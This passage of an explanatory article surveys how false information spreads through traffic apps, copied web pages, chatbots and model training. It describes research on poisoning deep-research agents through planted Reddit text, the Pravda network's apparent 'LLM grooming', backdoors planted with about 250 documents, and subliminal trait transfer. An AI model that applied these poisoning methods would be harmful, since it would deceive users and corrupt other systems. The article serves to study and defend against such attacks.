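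The researchers altered the GPS readings in software and left out wind and sensor noise. Their claim that the attack is stealthy depends on the 10 m tolerance of many single-drone defences. However, the simulated offset appears all at once, so an outlier test might reject it. The study's one real example of a mass failure is a Hong Kong drone show at which 46 drones crashed. That failure involved jamming, so it is not evidence that false positions spread through real swarms.

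### Traffic maps and the majority of phones

Traffic maps connect cars that never exchange a message. Unlike collaborative perception, they have been in everyday use for more than a decade.

The tests by Wang and colleagues showed that a single simulated car could create a jam on Waze if the road was otherwise empty. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Ghost Riders*, also examined how Waze resolved conflicting reports. They sent groups of slow and fast simulated cars down the same road and inferred this formula from the speeds that appeared on the map:

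displayed speed = (s·n + a·m) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of cars in the larger group, s is that group's speed, m is the number of cars in the smaller group, and a is the average speed of all the cars. If nine phones report 65 miles an hour and one reports 0, the average is 58.5, but the formula gives 64.4. It almost ignores the stationary phone, which is sensible if someone has stopped by the roadside. Waze showed congestion on a highway when the speed was below 40 miles an hour. If three phones report 25 and two report 65, the average is 41, just above that threshold, but the formula gives 31.4, so the map shows a jam. A rule that suppresses isolated errors thus gives extra weight to anyone who controls most of the phones.

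An attacker could also keep the jam going. In a 50-minute test, three simulated cars drove slowly past the same spot every ten minutes while two others, standing in for honest drivers, passed at high speed. The jam stayed on the map the whole time. False accident reports were similarly easy to maintain. Waze removed a report after two users in a row had marked it "not there", but the attacker's other devices, which Waze treated as separate users, could interrupt the count by thanking the device that had filed the report.

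After the researchers reported their findings, most of the changes Waze made protected users' privacy. From October 2015 the app sent a phone's location only while the user was driving, which made it harder to track people. Waze later required verification by text message before it showed identifying information about nearby users, but the researchers got past this with a temporary phone number. *Ghost Riders* does not report a change to how Waze calculated speeds.

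The researchers proposed checking which phones have been physically near each other. Two phones that are close together would use a short-range connection to confirm this to the service, and over time these confirmations would form a network. A simulated phone cannot be physically near another phone, so it can join the network only through the attacker's real phones. A cluster of fakes stands out because few links connect it to everyone else. In simulations, an attacker needed about 60,000 links to honest users, spread over 500 real phones, to hide 3,000 fake devices reasonably well.

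Simon Weckert's handcart of 99 phones, which created a jam on Google Maps in 2020, shows a limit of checking for physical presence. The phones were really on the street, so such a check could have accepted them. The mistake was to assume that each phone represented a separate car. According to Android Authority, each had its own SIM card and was using Maps for navigation, and the jam appeared only while the cart was moving. Google told 9to5Google that it normally treats many devices running Maps in one place as proof of a traffic jam. In a statement quoted by Digital Trends, it said that its traffic data comes from several sources, including phone locations and user contributions. On an otherwise empty street, one person could supply both.

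Soon after the demonstration, Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020) called such attacks "road traffic poisoning". They pointed out that virtual devices and software-controlled radios had created new ways to carry out the attacks, so an attacker might not need a cart. *Strategic Information Attacks on Incentive-Compatible Navigational Recommendations in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2023) cites work in which fake users changed how busy roads, public transport and popular places appeared on Google Maps. Fake users therefore remained a problem after the Waze study, although Google may have closed these gaps since.

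The 2023 paper also models an attack without false speed reports. The attacker invents users who request routes along other roads. The service predicts that those roads will fill up and sends real drivers down the road the attacker has chosen, perhaps past a particular business. As in the attacks described in *PRADA*, the invented users never drive. If enough real drivers follow the service's advice, their phones will report a genuine traffic jam on the chosen road.

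## Automated writing mistaken for independent evidence

Waze gave extra weight to the speed that most phones reported, even if one person controlled most of the phones. People and software make a similar mistake when they treat ten pages derived from one source as ten independent sources. Automated writing makes this false confirmation easy to produce, because software can turn one report into many pages with different wording.

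### What five copies are worth

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone looks for evidence, so the odds are 1 to 9. A source then reports it. If the source would report a true claim of this kind 60% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, its report is three times as likely if the claim is true. This factor of 3 is the *likelihood ratio*, and each independent source multiplies the odds by it:

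odds after n independent sources = (1/9) × 3ⁿ

Five independent sources raise the odds to 243 to 9, or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. But if the last four copied the first without checking, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. Their likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 9 and the probability at 25%.

The middle column of the table shows a mixed case, where each text after the first has a 50% chance of being a copy and is otherwise independent. Each of these later texts has a likelihood ratio of (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 1.33.

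| Texts that make the claim | All independent | Later texts copied half the time | Later texts all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 31% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 37% | 25% |
| 4 | 90% | 44% | 25% |
| 5 | 96% | 51% | 25% |

A copy counts as evidence if the copier checks the claim first. If an editor reprints 90% of the true claims she receives and 20% of the false ones, her reprint adds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which is higher than the original source's. A story from an outlet that would publish the claim whether or not it was true has a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither the story nor a hundred copies of it should move the probability from 10%.

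In a feedback loop, the system itself can produce the copies. Suppose an AI tool finds one page that supports the claim, which justifies a 25% probability that the claim is true. Someone publishes the tool's answer as a new page, and the tool later finds that page and counts it as fresh evidence. Over four such rounds, the probability rises to 50%, 75%, 90% and then 96%. Each round triples the odds, so the loop gain, measured in odds, is 3. Language models don't calculate odds this way, but the example illustrates how far a reader's confidence can exceed the evidence if nobody notices the copying.

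### From a page to an answer and back to a page

Kumari's *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?* describes how this could happen to a product review that, for example, overstates a gadget's battery life.

1. A technology website tests the gadget and publishes the review.
2. An AI system summarizes the review, and a second website turns the summary into a buying guide.
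3. A third website rewrites the guide, perhaps with additions from a chatbot.
4. Someone asks an AI tool about the gadget. The tool uses *retrieval*, which means that it looks up documents at the moment of answering and gives them to a language model as source material. It finds all three pages, and they agree about the battery.
5. The answer ends up on a new page, which a later search can find.

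The example is hypothetical. Researchers have measured single steps of this path, but apparently nobody has followed one claim all the way round.

The supply of machine-written pages is the best-measured step. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organization Pew Research Center, estimated it from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The study used 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots covering January 2021 to July 2026. A detector made by the company Pangram scored each text for signs of AI authorship. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages dated after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was 35%. In the 2026 samples, the rate was about 9% for .com addresses, under 5%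 for .org and around 1% for .edu and .gov.

These figures depend on the detector, which also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when almost nobody published AI text. If it still wrongly flags human writing at that rate, the 10% figure is about one percentage point too high, although any AI text it misses would have the opposite effect. Pew Research Center checked 62,370 pages with Pangram's commercial detector. The two detectors agreed on 96% of them, but they would agree on roughly 90% by chance alone because both rate most pages as human.

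The 35% figure has a narrower basis because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random sample. Neither figure measures how many pages are wrong or how many repeat another page.

AI search tools cite machine-written pages. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different sources, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram's detector rated about 16% of those as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot.

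The true share may be higher. Allaham and Diakopoulos also tested the detector on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and it missed about 31%, assuming AI wrote them all. Almost all the AI-generated sources came from outside the 25 most-cited websites. Most of the cited sites appeared only once, so a reader would have little experience to judge them by. Pew also used a Pangram detector, so the two studies could share its mistakes. Their agreement that AI text is common is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods would be.

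### An encyclopedia made from another encyclopedia

Other AI systems use Grokipedia as a source, although it is itself written by AI. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the encyclopedia in October 2025. On the encyclopedia's second day, Fortune (2025) counted 885,279 articles, many of which cited Wikipedia. By mid-January 2026 it had more than six million, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. EDMO also cites the fact-checking organization PolitiFact, which found that Grokipedia's articles often come almost entirely from Wikipedia and that their sourcing is worse where the two differ. An answer that cites both encyclopedias may therefore rest on one source.

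In January 2026 the Guardian tested GPT-5.2, then the newest model in ChatGPT. The model cited Grokipedia nine times in response to more than a dozen questions, according to the reprint in Ammon News, *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. Topics included the salaries of Iran's Basij paramilitary force and the life of Richard Evans, a British historian who testified against the Holocaust denier David Irving. Dataconomy adds that the Guardian had already debunked some of the claims about Evans. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia content also appeared in answers from Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

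These questions are too few to show how common this is. The marketing-software company Ahrefs did a much larger count, which beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* quotes from The Verge. Across 13.6 million prompts, Grokipedia appeared in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses, or about 2%, and Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million, or about 21%.

Where the citations occur matters more than the average. In the Guardian's test, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on obscure subjects, where there are fewer other pages to contradict an error and a user is less likely to recognize it. It did not cite Grokipedia on subjects where Grokipedia's errors had been widely reported, such as the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

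### One comment in many searches

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech, examines AI agents that break a question into many web searches and combine the results into a report with citations. The researchers found that differently worded questions on one topic kept leading to the same few pages, often Reddit discussions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 different questions comparing products. Anyone can post on Reddit, so a person who wants a false claim repeated could post it in one of these discussions.

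Researchers tested three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions in 11 topics. The agents ran real Google searches. If the results included a chosen page, the researchers' software added about 13 words praising an invented product or business to the short excerpt the agent saw. The researchers published nothing false on the web, and an agent whose search missed the page never saw the addition. In one run, the software added a sentence about a non-existent restaurant called Sol Azteca to the text Co-STORM received. Co-STORM's report listed the restaurant among the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas, and cited a Reddit discussion as the source.

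| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invention, all runs | Report named it, if the page was returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's headline range of 38% to 51%, shown in the last column, counts only runs in which the agent saw the false text. Across all runs, about a fifth to just over a third of the reports named the invention.

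Thirteen extra words carry a lot of weight in a short excerpt, so another test used whole Reddit discussions with about 130 words added at the end. The false text then made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but 18% to 31% of all reports still named the invention. The agents did not judge the parts of a page separately, so the added text came in with the rest of the page.

Results varied widely between topics. When STORM saw the altered page, it always named an invented alternative to a US roadside-assistance club but never named an invented cryptocurrency. Each topic had only a few runs, so these rates are imprecise. In another test, Co-STORM answered 460 questions about dietary supplements and similar compounds, many of them poorly studied. In 10% of its reports, it recommended a compound that does not exist.

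Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial products, because that would have meant publishing the false text, but they recorded which sources two of these products cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research, so exposure to this kind of attack probably differs a lot between products. The three agents they attacked all used GPT-4o-mini to write their reports, a small model that was already old in 2026. A newer model might be less likely to repeat the false text.

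Some evidence comes from live systems. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how a journalist fooled both with a single page on a personal website. The page was an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. The subject was easy to take over because nobody else had any reason to write about it. After a draft of the Cornell paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community on supplements recognized that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through their forum, and changed how they moderate it.

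One of the Cornell researchers told 404 Media that a short text can be particularly convincing to a language model if it closely resembles the user's question. This resemblance makes the text relevant, but it is not evidence that the text is true.

A second opinion from another AI tool may not help, because both tools may draw on the same pages. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of the user-written pages that repeatedly appeared within a topic, about a fifth of all such pages that either tool found. If both tools use the same comment, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that comment. The attack is also hard to detect from its language. Some filters look for garbled text, which earlier attacks produced, but here the planted sentences were more fluent than ordinary Reddit comments, so such a filter would have removed genuine comments and kept the false ones.

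### Planted stories or missing ones

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, copies stories on a far larger scale. It has about 150 sites, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites do no reporting of their own and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Sadeghi and Blachez's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). Few people read the sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of under 1,000 daily visitors for one of them.

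Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argue that the network is aimed at chatbots. This would be *data poisoning*, which means planting false or harmful data where a system will learn from it or look it up. Some writers call it "LLM grooming" when the target is a language model.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

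Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute both the size of the problem and its cause in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland in April 2025. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), and the citation supported the falsehood in only four of those.

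In their reply, Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Almost all 34 appeared in answers to narrowly worded questions about details found in Pravda stories and hardly anywhere else, including claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They argue that if the network had groomed the models successfully, its stories should also have turned up in answers to broader questions.

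They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it. The last objection is hard to assess from outside because NewsGuard's published breakdown has a separate category for debunked claims. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard used only stories the network had spread. The reply also included three broad claims that major news organizations had already debunked.

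The reply's 416 answers come from only 13 questions, which the researchers put to each of the four chatbots eight times. Three of the chatbots gave almost the same answer each time a question was repeated, so most of the repeats add little evidence. The study therefore gives only a rough idea of how often users would see such claims, and all four chatbots have since switched to newer models.

The inference about the cause is also less certain than the figures. Large numbers of copies would be most effective in data voids, where nobody else has written anything, so deliberate planting would also produce citations that cluster there. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to exploit data voids. Lawfare argues that some chatbot errors come from stories that reached search results on their own, and others from direct attempts to corrupt the systems. Alyukov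 and colleagues note that someone can create a data void artificially. Their results make it unlikely that the network had much influence on ordinary questions in spring 2025, but don't establish whether it filled data voids by chance or on purpose.

Even a cautious answer can give a copied story some credibility. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting its claim, about a third presented the claim as one of several conflicting reports. A reader would conclude that somebody had investigated and reached a different conclusion, though the site had only republished someone else's text.

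The stories can also reach a chatbot through more reputable pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network in Wikipedia, which both search tools and model developers use heavily. Future models may also learn from the network's own pages, which are becoming more available to developers. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026).

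### From a headline to a trade

A person who reads a chatbot's answer can stop and check it, but trading programs that buy and sell on the news work too fast for that. Other programs then respond to the resulting price changes. In three well-known cases, false or outdated news moved share prices within minutes. People wrote the text each time, so these cases show how automated action spreads an error but are not examples of automated writing.

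On September 8, 2008, shares of United Airlines' parent company fell from about $12 to $3 within minutes because of a 2002 Chicago Tribune article reporting United's bankruptcy. The article was still in the online archive of a sister newspaper in Florida, whose website automatically listed its most-viewed business stories. Early on a Sunday morning, when the site had few readers, very few visits were enough to put the old article on that list. Google's news crawler found the link there. The page did not show the article's original date, so the crawler gave it a current one.

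On Monday, an employee of an investment research firm found the article through a search and sent a summary to subscribers of Bloomberg's financial information service. Investors and trading programs then sold shares, though how much of the selling was automatic is unclear. After the company denied the story, the shares recovered most of the loss and ended the day about 11% down. Anyone who saw the article on the newspaper's site, in Google News and on Bloomberg had seen only one report, with nothing new in it except an incorrect date.

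On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 1% within roughly two minutes and recovered a few minutes later, once AP staff and the White House had denied the report. Many observers blamed programs that scan news and social media for alarming words, but nobody has established how much of the fall these programs caused. A program that tracks only prices can also sell because others are selling, without processing the message. It then treats the falling price as separate evidence of bad news, although the same false message caused it.

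The third case included a feedback loop between the news and the market. On the morning of April 7, 2025, President Trump's new tariffs were driving down share prices. An interviewer on Fox News asked his economic adviser Kevin Hassett about a possible 90-day pause in the tariffs, and Hassett avoided a clear answer. Later that morning, accounts on X claimed he had said that Trump was considering one. CNBC showed the claim in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published it based on CNBC's headline. US shares gained more than $2 trillion within about ten minutes, then lost most of the gain when the White House called the report fake news.

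People wrote the posts, and journalists decided to run the banner and the Reuters story. The speed of the price changes suggests that programs did much of the trading, but there is no public breakdown. Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries two days later, but that doesn't make the report about Hassett true.

CNBC later said it had aired the unconfirmed claim while trying to keep up with the market's movements. The first posts had helped cause those movements, so the rising prices made the claim look more newsworthy, and the banner then pushed prices higher. A trader who first gave the claim a 10% chance of being true, then counted the post, the banner, the Reuters story and the price rise as four independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have reached 90%. All four stemmed from the same misreported interview, so the trader should have reached 25% at most. The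 recording of the interview was the independent evidence, since it showed what Hassett had said.

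## Models trained on data that other models made

Deleting a false web page may stop a chatbot from repeating it, but this does not help if the model learned the falsehood in training. The model can also repeat the falsehood in new pages, from which later models learn. Developers also deliberately train models on generated text. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that they now do so at almost every stage of building a language model.

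Training models on other models' output can do two kinds of damage. *Model collapse* is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained, generation after generation, on the output of earlier models. It can happen without an attacker. *Inherited manipulation* occurs when someone plants a falsehood or a hidden behaviour in one model and later models learn it from that model's output. A remedy for one can make the other worse, since keeping old data limits collapse but also keeps whatever an attacker planted there.

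### How a bell curve shrinks

A bell curve is about the simplest generative model. It has two parameters, a mean and a variance (a measure of spread). Suppose the original curve has a variance of 1.

1. Draw 100 numbers from the curve.
2. Fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make these 100 numbers most probable.
3. Draw 100 new numbers from the fitted curve and throw the old ones away.
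4. Go back to step 2.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. The numbers lie slightly closer to that mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average 1% too small. The next sample comes from this narrower curve, and its fitted variance is on average another 1% smaller. After t generations, the expected variance is 0.99^t times the original, which is about 37% of it after 100 generations. In the recurrence for errors in a loop, the expected lost share of the variance has a gain of 0.99 and a new loss of 0.01 per round, so it approaches 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, where no variance is left.

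A few runs with unusually high variance pull this average up. In the median run, only about 13% of the variance remains after 100 generations. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 makes each variance estimate correct on average, so the expected variance stays at 1, but the variance in the median run still falls to about 36%. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with this correction the variance tends to zero with probability 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run is what matters, because nobody can afford to train many chains of large language models and average them.

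Rare items disappear first. If an item occurs once in a large dataset and the next dataset is a random draw of the same size, the item has a 37% chance of dropping out, and nothing in the loop can bring it back.

The outcome changes completely if some of the original data stay in use. The table shows the expected variance under three rules.

| What each new generation learns from | After 10 generations | After 100 | In the long run |
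|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers from the previous model | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 90 numbers from the previous model and 10 fresh ones from the original curve | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| All earlier numbers and 100 new ones from the previous model | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Under the third rule, the first generation loses 1% of the variance, the second 0.25% and the third 0.11%, because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. The total loss never exceeds about 1.6%, however long the loop runs.

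### The dispute over old data

Shumailov and colleagues made the first rule famous in a Nature paper. They call the loss of rare cases *early* collapse. In *late* collapse, the model's output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety. They attribute collapse to the sampling error shown in the bell-curve example, imperfect training methods, and models that are too simple for their data.

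The main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and Wikipedia text. Each model wrote continuations of every passage, and the next model learned from them. Later models were worse at predicting real text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

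The models generated their text by searching for likely continuations, which favours common phrasing. Taori and Hashimoto found that repetition grew much faster with that kind of search than with random sampling, so the search may have caused part of the loss.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose when the stories generated by each model replaced the previous training data, but stayed the same or fell when they were added to it. Because accumulation also made the dataset larger, the researchers ran a control with purely generated datasets of the same size. The error still rose, though more slowly.

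They also proved that in linear models, which predict a value as a weighted sum of inputs, the squared error stays below a fixed limit if data accumulates across generations. Earlier work had shown that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces the old.

Even when data accumulated, the error rose slowly in a test with images of faces, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" children's stories in the language experiment, so that experiment shows the value of keeping the original dataset but doesn't test this with human writing.

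*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, in a simplified setting, that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and generated data unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the bounded error that Gerstgrasser and colleagues report, because a bounded error can still be much larger than the error from the same amount of real data. After 100 generations under the third rule in the table, the dataset holds 10,000 numbers and its expected variance is 1.6% too low, about 160 times the 0.01% shortfall for 10,000 numbers from the original curve. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind to define collapse.

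Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some definitions require error to grow without limit, while others count any increase in error, the loss of rare cases or the appearance of invented material. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said accumulating data had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

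Even a single paper can mix up the definitions. Shumailov and colleagues also proved that the fitted bell curve moves further and further from the original. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the curve's mean wanders at random, not because rare cases vanish. They add that in the OPT-125m experiment the error eventually levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, so the later models were worse but not useless.

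Schaeffer and colleagues do not expect future models to fail catastrophically, but they expect rare cases to disappear, though the rate is unknown. In a simple resampling model, the time until only one item remains grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so developers could train trillions of models before reaching that point. An item that occurs only once could still disappear in the first round. Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both this paper and the 2024 accumulation study, so the two are not independent.

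### Newer results and current practice

Later work qualifies the reassuring result. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that accumulation prevents collapse only if the model and data meet certain mathematical requirements. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which many image generators use. With 10% fresh data in each generation, their output gradually spread out instead of narrowing, and moved away from the real data. The bell curve holds up better at the same percentage because its only errors come from sampling, while a neural network adds its own.

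*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes a way to avoid model collapse in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Developers keep all earlier data, have a strong labeller supply verified answers to newly generated questions, and train each generation of the model from the same base model. But *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that such remedies assume that a developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the data or has correct labels. All of these assumptions may be false for a developer who collects text from the web.

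The predictions of total collapse assume that generated data replace all other data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise calls collapse inevitable when models train only on generated data. Developers do not build large models this way. Old text stays online, developers filter what they collect, and Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Schaeffer and colleagues say that leading companies have already collected large amounts of human text from before the web filled with generated pages.

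The argument that models will be safe depends on old data staying in the training set and, in some proofs, on generated data not accumulating at an accelerating rate. The first condition fits current practice reasonably well. The second is uncertain, since Pew estimates that about a tenth of web pages already contain AI text. Data that developers count as human may also be partly generated, because people hired to annotate training data sometimes use AI models to do the work, as Kolt and colleagues note.

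Researchers also disagree about whether successive models share weights, the internal numbers that a model learns. *SIGMA* (2026) describes real pipelines as passing on both data and weights, which would let errors accumulate in both. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading model that had started from its predecessor's weights. However, their examples end with models from around the start of 2025, and they consider only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

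### A fixed number of poisoned documents

An attacker who poisons training data wants a rare pattern to persist. The planted text often creates a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study from October 2025 in which about 250 documents were enough to do this, whatever the size of the model or dataset. Anthropic carried out that study together with the Alan Turing Institute and Britain's AI Security Institute.

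Larger datasets would offer protection if an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data. If that share were 0.1%, an attacker would need 1,000 documents in a dataset of a million and a million in a dataset of a billion. If 250 documents are enough in both cases, they make up 0.025% of the smaller dataset and 0.000025% of the larger one.

The finding applies once the documents are in the training set. It doesn't show how many would reach it from the open web, or whether a second model would learn the backdoor from the first model's output.

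### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it, an effect they call *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982", without mentioning cats.
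3. The researchers train a second model, the student, on these lists alone.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes answers "cat", as the teacher would.

Cloud and colleagues observed the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. A filter for mentions of cats would remove nothing. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that people cannot see the relevant patterns in the data, but that comparing the student model's internal activity before and after training can reveal the new preference.

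In this set-up, the teacher and student start as identical models. Public text is therefore less of a danger, because it comes from many different models. A shared starting model is more likely inside a company that fine-tunes several models from one base. Restarting each generation from the same base, as in the remedy for collapse above, would also give teacher and student the same starting model if one of those generations produced the training data.

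Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. If that is right, other training methods may not pass on traits this way. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that a student model may acquire a related preference instead of the teacher's own. A developer who tests only for the original trait could therefore miss the change.

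### Through filters and across generations

Neither the 250-document study nor the work of Cloud and colleagues shows that a planted behaviour can survive data filtering and then several generations of public text. Two other studies each test part of this process.

To examine the filters, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in stored copies of web pages with planted ones and processed the pages as a developer would. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. An attacker who targets a random page therefore has a 0.13% chance of getting a comment into the dataset. At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to reach 250 documents.

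The true chance is probably lower. In a larger count, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post them without an account, and the simulation left out moderators and spam protection. Other developers' filters may behave differently.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this step with GPT-4o-mini, it removed most of the triggers and exact wording that backdoors need but left most ordinary falsehoods intact. Only 1% to 7% of the attacks that depended on them survived, while plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65% of documents.

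The researchers then trained models on texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these texts made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without them. After further training on clean instructions and answers, this increase shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. That model had only 1.3 billion weights, so the result may not hold for much larger commercial models.

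*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier research had shown poisoned behaviour surviving a model's own safety training, but had not tried to spread it to later generations of models. Liang and colleagues tested whether a poisoned model would pass on planted content. They put false or biased content in 2% of the fine-tuning examples for an 8-billion-parameter model. With ordinary poisoning methods, at most 1.1% of the text the model then generated contained the planted content, and usually less than 0.5%. (Their paper's summary says less than 0.1%.) The loop gain was thus at most about 0.55. The rate was low mainly because developers ask a model about many subjects when they generate training data. In the collections of questions that the researchers checked, at most 0.24% concerned the planted topics.

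Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that inserts the planted sentence into answers on unrelated subjects, so the model learns to repeat it in many contexts. The full method also blends the sentence into the surrounding text. The sentence then appeared in 14% to 58% of the generated text, about a 7- to 29-fold gain in the first round. A version without the blending reached up to 88%. Growth at that rate must soon stop because the share cannot exceed 100%. Over five generations, the ordinary attack's success rate dropped sharply after the first generation, while the new attack's held steady or rose.

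In that test, each model learned from text generated by the one before it, and the paper describes no filtering between generations. The planted sentences could also look out of place, as when an opinion about Donald Trump appeared in a travel plan for Africa. A detector based on abrupt changes in the text's predictability caught 87% of randomly placed sentences, but only 29% of those that were better placed and had a smoother transition. It also wrongly flagged about 14% of clean examples.

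Neither study sent planted text through public pages, filters and several generations of models. A falsehood might also persist without passing from model to model. If developers keep collecting the same old pages, those pages can reintroduce it in every generation.

### Generated scenes and automatic labels for driving

The developer of a self-driving car can use a large model to label recorded drives, or a generator to create scenes that are too rare or dangerous to record. Suppose the labelling model misses 2% of pedestrians, mostly people partly hidden by parked cars. Of 1,000 recorded pedestrians, 20 get no label, and the car's software learns to treat such people as background. If the developer tests the software against labels from the same model, these mistakes count as correct answers. Laser scans, or a person checking a sample of the recordings, could reveal the mistakes because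 the errors in those checks have different causes from the model's.

Total collapse is less of a concern with driving data than with web text, because every real drive adds new camera and laser measurements. The automatic labels need more scrutiny because, as in Taori and Hashimoto's calibration result, errors can build up if each version of the labelling model is trained mainly on the previous version's labels.

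Generated images can also carry a backdoor. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes an attack in which a poisoned image generator produces pictures with hidden triggers, and a model trained on those pictures inherits the malicious behaviour. A developer of self-driving software who trained on scenes from an outside generator could be exposed to the same attack, although the evidence so far comes mostly from diffusion models.

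A developer can check a scene generator by recreating a recorded drive and comparing how the car's software brakes and steers in the real and generated versions. Close agreement would support using the generator for similar situations. It would give much less support for using it on rare accidents, where developers most need generated scenes, because there are few recordings to compare them with.

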